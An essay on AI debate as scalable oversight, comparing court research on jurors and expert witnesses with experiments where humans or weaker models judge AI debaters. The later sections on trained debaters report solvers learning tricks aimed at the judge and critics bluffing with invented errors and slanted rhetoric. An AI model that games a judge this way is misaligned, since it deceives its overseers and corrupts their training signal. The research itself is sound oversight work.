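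Legal training does not seem to teach this skill. Austin cites 1988 research in which psychology students got better at applying statistical rules during graduate school, while law students didn't. In Chorn and Kovera's 2019 experiments, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, 111 judges received a psychologist's expert report on a person's intelligence. The judges were no more critical when the test was unreliable, or when the psychologist already expected a particular result, than when the testing was sound.

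Surveys of judges are harder to interpret. According to CSAFE (2025), an American research center for forensic evidence, judges with more training in forensic science report excluding more forensic evidence. They could be recognizing more bad evidence, or they could have become stricter about all of it. Beecher-Monas argues, based on court decisions, that judges reject uncontroversial science and also admit science with no basis, so strictness alone would not correct both errors.

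### Better detection or more distrust

The Supreme Court expected that judges would admit some bad science. It relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect the jury from it. Cross-examination and contrary evidence are close to what a debater does to its opponent, so experiments on whether they work are about the closest court research comes to AI debate.

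An opponent may help jurors tell sound studies from flawed ones, or may only make them more skeptical of every expert, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose jurors hear 200 experts in separate cases, 100 relying on sound studies and 100 on flawed ones. Jurors decide correctly when they accept a sound study or reject a flawed one.

| Jurors | Sound studies accepted | Flawed studies accepted | Right decisions out of 200 |
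|---|---|---|---|
| Hear no opponent | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Hear an opponent and distrust every expert more | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Hear an opponent and detect flaws better | 80 | 40 | 140 |

A researcher who tested only flawed studies would see acceptance fall from 80 to 40 either way, and might conclude that the opponent had taught the jurors something. But jurors who only became more distrustful would also reject 40 more sound studies. If 180 of the 200 studies had been sound, their distrust would have reduced the number of correct decisions from 148 to 84.

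A judge who distrusts both sides of an AI debate equally will stay at about 50% whichever side is right. If the developer uses that verdict as a training signal, a truthful debater and a deceptive one get the same reward, which pushes neither to change. Distrust does less harm where refusal is the safe default, as when someone claims that a powerful system is ready for release.

In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera, members of the public read a transcript of a child abuse trial in which a defense expert described a study. Depending on the version of the transcript, the study was sound, had no control group, or had a confound. Some people also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticized the defense expert's methods or didn't mention them. People who read this opposing testimony were more likely to convict, regardless of whether the study was sound or the opposing expert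 had criticized it. The opposing testimony made them more distrustful but no better at detecting flaws.

A second experiment by the same researchers, in 2009, was slightly more encouraging. When the opposing expert discussed methods, jurors rated a study with a control group as more valid than one without, but their verdicts didn't change. This is a serious gap for a debate judge, whose verdict decides the debaters' rewards. Opposing experts can also harm a whole field's reputation. In a 2004 experiment on eyewitness evidence that Austin describes, adding one lowered people's ratings of psychology as a science.

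The evidence on cross-examination is also mixed. In an experiment by Austin and Kovera, published in 2015, students heard an expert on eyewitness identification whose study either had a control group or didn't. The students rated the study with a control group as more valid when the lawyer questioned the expert at length about methods, but they rated both versions highly when the lawyer attacked only the expert's credentials. Austin cautions that a missing control group is easier to recognize than most flaws, and that the students could partly see it without help.

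Cross-examination has failed when flaws were harder to spot. In a 1999 experiment, informed questioning didn't help when a study's measurements didn't capture what they were supposed to. Questioning also didn't help the 192 mock jurors in Chorn and Kovera's 2019 experiment tell a good intelligence test from a bad one. In one version, the psychologist even admitted during questioning that her test might be invalid because she had tested only children whom the school already suspected of needing remedial classes.

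So opposition seems to help people see flaws they could almost see already. Debate has to do more, because it is meant to expose flaws that a person would miss. The psychologist Margaret Kovera, reviewing this work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, reports that in court experiments an opposing expert did help jurors after using a visual demonstration to walk them through a study's flaws and explain why they undermined its conclusion. Debaters could learn to do the same, but a dishonest debater could also learn to give a clear demonstration of a flaw that isn't there.

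Some attacks reduce trust in an expert without identifying any flaw. In a 1990 experiment that Austin describes, people trusted an expert less after a lawyer asked a question that cast doubt on the expert's credibility, even if the expert denied the suggestion or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same tactic didn't work against the alleged victim. Perhaps people felt able to judge her story for themselves but had to rely on impressions of the expert. A debater could make a similar insinuation in one sentence, and judges would have to rely on impressions for most of a technical debate.

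Filtering evidence may also make people too trusting of what gets through. Austin cites 2009 research in which mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence when they encountered it in a trial than when they read it elsewhere, perhaps because they assumed a judge had already approved it. Debate judges who see a quotation marked as verified by software might similarly assume that someone has checked the argument around it.

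These experiments offer only one clue about which people make good judges. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, reports that jurors who enjoy effortful thinking understood the problem of a missing control group better than other jurors did. Effort also depends on the situation. In an experiment on persuasion, students read arguments for or against compulsory final exams. Those who thought the exams would affect them responded to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought the exams were ten years away responded more to the number of arguments. A person who judges debates all day, on questions that make no difference to them, may also be swayed by the number of arguments.

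### What holds a human expert back

Jurors who cannot follow an economist's testimony still have some protection, because she could face consequences for misleading them. She testifies under oath, so lying about what her data show is a crime. Her career could also suffer, because opposing lawyers can read out what she said in earlier cases, and colleagues may lose respect for her if she uses a method in court that she would not defend at a conference.

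These restraints are weaker than they sound. It is hard to convict someone of perjury for an opinion, and partisanship can help an expert's career. Goldman observes that an expert whom defendants regularly hire has an economic interest in continuing to give them strong testimony. Haack's *Trials & tribulations* (2003) quotes the Supreme Court's 1858 complaint that opposite expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount". Still, an expert who invents data for one case risks a good deal.

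Unlike an expert witness, an AI debater takes no meaningful oath and has no professional reputation to lose. The closest thing it has to a career is its training, which rewarded it for convincing the judge. A developer can try to create a substitute by checking a sample of debates afterwards and penalizing any debater that made a false statement. This would work more like a professional reputation than an oath, and it would deter only false statements that the developer can recognize.

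Time also limits a human expert. The mills' economist may have only a few months to prepare, so she has to choose which calculations to run. She has probably never rehearsed in front of this jury and will not get a second attempt. An AI debater can try hundreds of calculations between turns and may have had thousands of rehearsals in training.

The economist also shares most of her limits with the jurors. She can keep only a few things in mind at once, she gets tired, and she has to understand her own argument in human terms before she can explain it. Jurors have spent their lives noticing when other people exaggerate or avoid a question. But if an AI makes an argument that no person could have thought of, it may contain a trick that jurors haven't learned to suspect. When the debater's abilities exceed the judge's in this way, findings about jurors and economists may stop applying, and experiments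 with trained debaters give a better idea of what happens as the gap grows.

### An opponent of equal strength

A defender of debate can reply that all of this is true of one AI system facing a person alone, but that in a debate it faces another system with the same abilities, which can probably see through whatever it invents. The two sides in court are not always so evenly matched. One side may have the better economist, or the only one, and the lawyer who cross-examines an expert usually knows much less about the subject than the expert does.

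Court research suggests that this difference matters a great deal. When Kovera and two colleagues gave lawyers the same harassment case that the Florida judges had read, 95% said they would try to exclude the psychologist's testimony, whether or not her study was flawed. Of those who would object, only about 5% mentioned the study's validity, and half of those named the wrong flaw. In Austin's experiment, lawyers rated an unreliable intelligence test lower, but the questions they wrote for the psychologist didn't expose the problem. A debater as capable as its opponent should be far better at finding the flaw and asking about it.

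The reply is weaker on whether the adjudicator understands a flaw once someone has found it. In several of the experiments on jurors, the researchers had already written an informed critique, so the jurors only had to understand it, and they often failed. Suppose a lawyer finds the flaw in one case out of 40, and the adjudicator understands half of the flaws that someone explains. The adjudicator then catches about 1% of flaws. With an AI opponent that finds 95% of them, the figure rises to about 48%. But even an opponent that found every flaw could not raise it above 50%, and it would fall again once the other debater learned to make arguments whose flaws this adjudicator doesn't understand.

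## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

Experiments on AI debate can test whether an opponent of equal ability helps a judge find the truth, because the researchers choose questions with known answers. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a long story and one or two rounds of argument about a hard question on it. The arguments did not make their answers significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues suspected that these judges had relied on what they could skim, so they hid the story and showed judges only what the debaters quoted. When people made the arguments, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, made them, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the story but used stronger AI debaters,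 and human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

Judges in these hidden-text experiments start with almost no opinion, and a genuine quotation from the text can settle a point. Debates about public health or AI safety are different because people often have an opinion already and no single text contains the answer.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 Americans with clear views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and the other half thought that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines don't work. All of them judged specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking viral aerosols. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, went through three rounds with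 the AI model GPT-4o, and answered again. Judges could ask questions in every round. The AI advocates could cite web pages, including pages of misinformation, but the judges could not open the pages.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% across 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% across 448 consultancies. The final ten-point gap probably overstates the benefit of having an opponent, because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The seven-point rise is more reliable evidence because it compares the same people before and after a debate, though less thoughtful judges might have gained less.

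In the consultancies, people readily deferred to a single AI. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth, but only 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. Judges with mainstream views were especially easy to mislead. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept their answer only 40% of the time.

After a debate, judges with mainstream and skeptical views of the pandemic were about equally accurate, at 71% and 69%. But the two groups were also about equally accurate beforehand, at 64% and 62%, so this is weaker evidence against the influence of prior beliefs than it seems. A person's general view of the pandemic was a poor guide to whether they would be right about a particular claim. For example, someone who trusts masks may reject a true claim that one kind of mask works poorly.

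Confidence in the first answer is a better measure of how firmly someone held a belief. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with confidence below 40%, but only 33% of those with confidence above 70%. Debate seems to work best on people who already suspect they may be mistaken.

Carro and colleagues tested prior beliefs more directly in the experiments with little-known technologies, which produced 507 human verdicts. Each question paired a true statement with a false one. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. People who think nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find the false statement more natural. The researchers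 asked people about this general belief first, and kept the numbers with true and false beliefs roughly equal.

Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 others who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group happened to start unusually low, so its 16-point rise may be partly luck. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 people who read a debate rose from 48% to 59%. After reading it, 58 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 25 switched from right to wrong, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

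An accuracy of 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The advantage over consultancy is also uncertain, because few people did consultancies. A rough 95% interval for the final difference runs from 2 percentage points in favor of consultancy to 22 in favor of debate.

Debate only partly removed the strong influence of general beliefs. In the main experiment, people with the true general belief went from 62% to 70%, and those with the false one went from 20% to 44%, so the gap shrank from 42 points to 26. People with the false belief stayed below 50% in every version of the experiment.

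In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, competing parties can cancel out a fact-finder's initial opinion, but here each debater had only three short turns. Longer debates might have closed more of the gap. Court judges probably would not have done much better, since the legal professionals in Kahan and colleagues' experiment divided along political lines like everyone else on questions outside the law.

### Voting, discussion and confidence

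Jurors discuss a case before they reach a verdict. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate and then discuss it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62%, but average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. This is only weak evidence about juries, because a short chat among strangers is a poor substitute for a jury's deliberation.

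Counting votes looked more useful. The researchers took people who had read the same debate, sorted them into groups of three, and used the majority's answer from before any discussion. These groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when confident people's votes counted for more. This is roughly what one would expect if people made unrelated mistakes. If each judge is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

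p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is about 63% when p is 59%. As with panels of court judges, voting does little to correct mistakes that everyone shares.

In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, where only one AI argued, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate experiment, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy rose too.

Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Their judges started at about 0.27. After debate they scored 0.23, slightly better than always reporting 50%, and after consultancy they scored 0.34, much worse.

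A developer could improve accuracy by keeping only the verdicts that judges are confident about, but probably not to the 99% that a decision to release a powerful system might require. In two of Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75%. Raising the cut-off to 85% increased accuracy only to 75% and kept just 28% of the verdicts. Michael and colleagues' judges did better, but they were wrong 12% of the time when they were at least 95% sure, even though they learned the right answer after every debate.

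In some cases, a judge's confidence is not a sign that the verdict is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about detective stories, and those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. The way the researchers chose the questions may explain this. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty, so a strong first impression would often have been wrong. If a developer trusts confident verdicts more, debaters gain more from finding questions on which first impressions mislead.

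### Slanted rhetoric

Liu and colleagues tested whether presentation could sway a judge even when an opponent could reply. Each of 369 participants judged one of 68 debates, which were based on four stories, without having read the story. In most of the debates, one side used slanted rhetoric meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

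Slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The researchers tried four styles, each with an estimated effect between 7 and 11 points, but had too few judges to establish the effect of any one style by itself.

The 8.6 points are half the difference between two groups. The side that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when it used slanted rhetoric and 50% when its opponent did. When neither side used it, the first side won 71%, but only 72 people judged those debates, so this figure could easily be off by ten points. The experiment shows clearly that it matters which side uses the rhetoric, but it does not show how much a side gains by adopting it when its opponent does not.

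In training, two copies of one model would probably both learn any style that wins. If the style works equally well for true and false answers, its advantage roughly cancels out, although the rhetoric may make it harder for the judge to find the evidence. A style that worked better for false answers would do more harm.

Recognizing the rhetoric did not make people better judges. The 88 people who correctly said which side had used it were less likely to choose that side (48%, against 63% of the others), but they were right about the culprit about as often (52%, against 51%). They seem to have distrusted the slanted side without getting better at telling whether it was right. Some court experiments found the same thing when jurors heard an opposing expert. People may also have made up their minds first and then called the side they had rejected biased, since the researchers asked about bias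 only after the verdict. About half of the people who read a plain debate also reported bias in it.

Court professionals might be less easily swayed. Baez and colleagues found that gruesome descriptions had no detectable effect on criminal judges and lawyers. Liu and colleagues found no such protection among people who said they were familiar with the style of rhetoric used in the debate. These findings don't conflict, because saying you know a technique is much weaker than having encountered it at work for twenty years.

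The effect of speaking order is harder to interpret. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to order. That effect would be the opposite of the one in the Polish experiment with criminal files, in which the part people read last had more influence. But the order was fixed within each story. The true accusation came first in two stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point difference may have arisen only because the second pair of stories was harder. To find out, researchers would have to run the same debates in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

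### How accuracy depends on the question

Even the plain detective debates were hard to judge. The table compares them with the other experiments.

| Questions | Who argued | Right before | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | People | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Science fiction stories | GPT-4 | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
| COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 61–63% | 70% | 60% |
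| Little-known technologies | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48–51% | 59% | 49% |
| Detective stories, plain debates | AI models | Not measured | 51% | Not tested |

In both the science fiction and the detective story experiments, the debaters knew a text that the judge had not read. Yet judges were right 84% of the time with the science fiction stories and 51% of the time with the detective stories. One reason may be that Michael and colleagues' judges, who heard debates about the science fiction stories, could see which quotations were genuine, ask questions, and continue for as long as they thought worthwhile, while Liu and colleagues' judges read six fixed turns and then chose. The misleading choice of suspect in the detective stories could also explain much of the difference, and nobody knows how many of these judges would have been right without a debate.

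These differences across procedures and questions are larger than most differences between groups of adjudicators in court research. A developer may gain more from letting judges question the debaters and check quotations than from recruiting a different kind of judge, though no one has compared the two.

### Which people judge better

None of these experiments compares court judges, lawyers or subject specialists with laypeople. Rahman et al., Carro et al. and Liu et al. all recruited judges through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and the judges in Michael et al. were mostly student debaters and researchers. The belief that court judges would be good at judging AI debates therefore still depends on evidence from courts.

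Some people seem to be better at judging than others. Michael and colleagues' two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck could account for part of this. If nine equally skilled judges each decided 18 debates, with an 84% chance of getting each one right, two or more would have perfect records about 5% of the time. Real differences in skill are more likely, but we can't tell from the experiment where they came from, because almost all the participants had practice in argument and there was hardly anyone to compare them with.

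Michael and colleagues also examined the roughly 25 debates between people that judges got wrong. Many of these errors had more than one cause. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer a false claim. A developer could prevent that last mistake by requiring a second round, without finding better judges. In 46%, the honest debater failed to present important evidence, so a better judge could have helped only by asking for it.

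Liu and colleagues asked participants to rate their experience of judging debates and taking part in them, as well as their familiarity with detective stories. None of these ratings was associated with higher accuracy. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who said they knew them least. That difference is barely statistically significant and is one of many comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that familiarity lowers accuracy. It does make a large benefit unlikely, at least for self-rated familiarity.

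The result is consistent with court records, in which general seniority seldom made a difference. But the experiment relied on people's own ratings of their debating experience, which are less reliable than records of a judge's years on the bench. Someone who chose 6 out of 7 may have had little experience. The researchers also didn't measure reasoning ability, and the only training they gave was one practice debate.

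The evidence judges focused on may matter more than their background. Among judges who explained their verdict, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Most of this difference came from one story about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16, many of whom focused on a colonel's large pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Looking for physical evidence therefore helps with some mysteries, but it is not a general skill that a developer could select judges for.

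An experiment that compared lawyers with laypeople would have to be fairly large. If laypeople are right 60% of the time and lawyers 70%, and each person judges one debate, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wistrich and colleagues recruited fewer court judges than that at five conferences. Researchers would need fewer people if each person judged ten debates, and they could also test whether people improve when told the right answer after each debate.

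### Debaters that had not practiced on their judges

In all of these experiments, the researchers told one side to defend a false answer. That side may be unusually weak when a model argues it, because companies train their models to be honest. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as a consultant, it lied so badly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants who defended the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time.

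Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. In their later experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 could probably answer most of the questions correctly, which would have helped the side with the true statement. The same tendency would help the false side on questions the model gets wrong, which are the questions where a developer most needs the debate to work.

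The debates were also short. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the two sides together had at most 600 words. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges could finish reading in little more than a minute, although the researchers excluded people who read implausibly fast. A short debate may be enough for a question about supersonic flight, but an argument about whether an AI agent sabotaged twelve hours of research would depend on many more steps. Jurors in a long trial have days to think about the evidence, and they know the result matters to someone. Liu and colleagues' participants received $4.50, plus 50 cents if they were right. People who practiced for months and had more at stake might judge debates considerably better.

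More capable debaters could cancel out that improvement. The AI debaters in these experiments followed written instructions and were not trained on the verdicts. Liu and colleagues came closest to selecting arguments for their effect on judges. They kept a slanted debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the slanted side and moved none away. This selection used no human verdicts, yet the rhetoric that passed it also swayed people. Training would select arguments using the judges' own verdicts.

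## Experiments with trained debaters and wider capability gaps

Court research has no data on parties who have practiced thousands of times before one judge, or on parties who are as much more capable than the judge as future AI systems may be. The closest evidence comes from experiments that use a weaker AI model as the debate judge, such as those in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A model can judge as many debates as training requires, and researchers can choose how much more capable the debaters are than the judge.

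*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early experiment with debaters trained to argue for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. Training them to win made the judge's verdicts 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain. This is encouraging, but developers mainly want the trained model to give better answers, and the experiment could not test that because the debaters' answers were assigned.

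### Training against a fixed judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported an experiment in which the model chose its own answer. The task was competition mathematics, where the researchers could check every result. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to write solutions as the solver and to attack them as the critic. In either role, it could reason privately before writing what the judge would read. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. Working alone, this judge solved about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

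The researchers compared this with two other ways of training the solver. In one, the same judge scored the solutions without input from a critic. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which shows roughly how well training can work when the reward is always right.

They tracked how closely the judge's verdicts followed the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is

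(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The measure is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. To see how it reveals judge hacking, suppose the solver writes 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, and then learns to please the judge without getting better at mathematics.

| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (of 70) | 63 | 68 |
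| Wrong solutions accepted (of 30) | 9 | 27 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 71% |
| Correlation with the truth | 0.61 | 0.15 |

A developer who saw only the reward would think that training was going well.

Similarly, without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, and so does not know when to stop training.

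On problems kept out of training, the solver's peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). With the answer key, it peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the key, but that gap was less than five points. The 45% figure is also uncertain, because the researchers trained with the answer key only once. If the true peak with the key were 75.9%, the low end of their estimate, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

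Some of the stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-sided game under control, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. A lone solver trained at the same pace would be a fairer comparison.

Without a critic, the solver learned to add remarks aimed at the judge that did nothing to solve the problem. One such trick appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers had not changed the judge, so the solutions alone must have caused this decline.

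With a critic, these tricks did not take over. The critic learned to point out real gaps in solutions, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, even when told to put the truth above winning and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding reduced its reward. The effect of instructions to mislead also faded, and a solver told to give wrong answers ended up about as accurate as one without that instruction. Telling a debater to be honest, as a court does with a witness, may therefore achieve little if the debater is rewarded for something else.

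Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the problems and found that skill at satisfying the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that the judge makes much the same errors on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A debater that finds one of these errors can then exploit it on almost any problem.

### Weaker judges and a right of reply

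To test a less able judge, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its evaluations to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary tests, adding the reply did not help with the normal judge.

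Changing the procedure therefore made up for much of the judge's lost ability. A required second round might have done the same for the people who stopped too early in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

When the solver could not reply, the critic mostly bluffed, often inventing errors, and the weakened judge accepted its claims. Once replies were allowed, the solver became aggressive too, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

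When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions, it learned to tell right from wrong. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely, or that the verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from. Similarly, jurors in the experiments on expert testimony often failed to take a flaw into account even after someone had found and explained it.

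### Why critiques had to be short

The results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary experiments without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' summary of the work. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and training went about equally well under all three, though at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They now think that debaters will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrain them.

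The word limits may keep critics from explaining the flaws that people most need help with, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. That is enough to point out that the bakeries' economist ignored the price of wheat, but perhaps not to show a juror why including it changes the answer.

Like the judge, people may be swayed by length. Of the four rhetorical styles that Liu and colleagues tested on human judges, extra length had the largest estimated effect, though the estimate is uncertain. Debaters in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues wrote only short turns, so those results give little evidence of how people would cope with long critiques from a trained debater.

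The critic also has the advantage of seeing the finished solution before it replies. The DeepMind team compares the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, since they keep only the solver's first answer after training. A court could not accept this, because a verdict won by lying harms the losing party.

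### A critic that kept fooling the judge

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less reassuring. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this hacking got worse as training went on.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. This judge would be unacceptable in a court. But the solver is still rewarded four times as often for a right solution as for a wrong one, so training still pushes it towards right answers, though more weakly than if the judge accepted 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The push disappears only when the critic can get the judge to reject right and wrong solutions equally often.

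Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the set-up. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of the problems they used and judge solutions well, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, and they updated all of its parameters.

The difficulty of the problems probably matters because it affects how many real errors the critic can find. If nearly every solution is right, a critic that raises only real errors will nearly always lose, so it can win often only by inventing them. When a quarter of the solutions are wrong, looking for real errors is a better strategy. But the word limit may matter as much, since Kenton and colleagues' critic overwhelmed the judge before they imposed one. Nobody has yet varied difficulty and the word limit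 separately.

### How much the capability gap matters

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge was only modestly weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap widens. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with rating E_G beats one with rating E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

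A player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. The researchers had models of varying general ability play four games between a supervisor, which in debate was the judge, and a system trying to defeat it. They then estimated the chance of successful supervision across a 400-point gap in general ability, if necessary through a chain in which each model, once supervised, supervises a stronger one.

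At a gap of 400 points, the estimate was 51.7% for debate, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates for the other games, which included finding hidden flaws in computer code, were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games.

Engels and colleagues found that, on three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge as debaters, probably because each debater faced an equally capable opponent. This supports the hope that debate can keep working as AI improves, provided judges improve too. However, these debaters only followed written instructions. Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted critic shows that training can give one side an advantage that its opponent doesn't cancel.

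Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that the gap in problem-solving ability poorly predicts whether debate helps. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each debate, a stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why. The table compares these debates with a consultancy in which the solver chose its own answer. The gain is measured by a score that averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything does badly.

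| Debaters and judge | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 | 31% |
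| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 53% |

The two Gemini models had the widest gap and still gained a lot, while the gpt-oss models had one of the narrowest gaps and gained almost nothing. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked whether the critic's objection was correct. In the pairs that failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge checked claims in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy, so hearing a critic seems to have made it check less.

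In the successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. They became better at detecting errors, unlike the jurors who only grew more distrustful after hearing an opposing expert. The explanation is still a hypothesis, though, because there were only five pairs.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up by the same researchers that adds mathematics, concludes that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold. Irving and Askell guessed in 2019 that human judges would have such a threshold. If people resemble these models, a developer should look for judges who work through an objection instead of noting that an expert raised it. Court experience may be poor preparation for this, because jurors and court judges are not allowed to look up outside facts to check what a witness tells them.

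Replies helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge but made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. Training most likely explains the difference. Elasky and colleagues' critics had not learned to bluff, and their reward did not depend on the verdict, so the solver had fewer false objections to answer.

### Resolving disagreements instead of arguing

If persuasion causes these problems, it may be better to remove the incentive for it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure modeled on human mediation. Two AI systems with different answers look for the specific premise or step they disagree on, examine the evidence on it, and may adopt each other's answer. The judge sees the exchange and checks the result. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time after this procedure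 and 49.2% after a debate.

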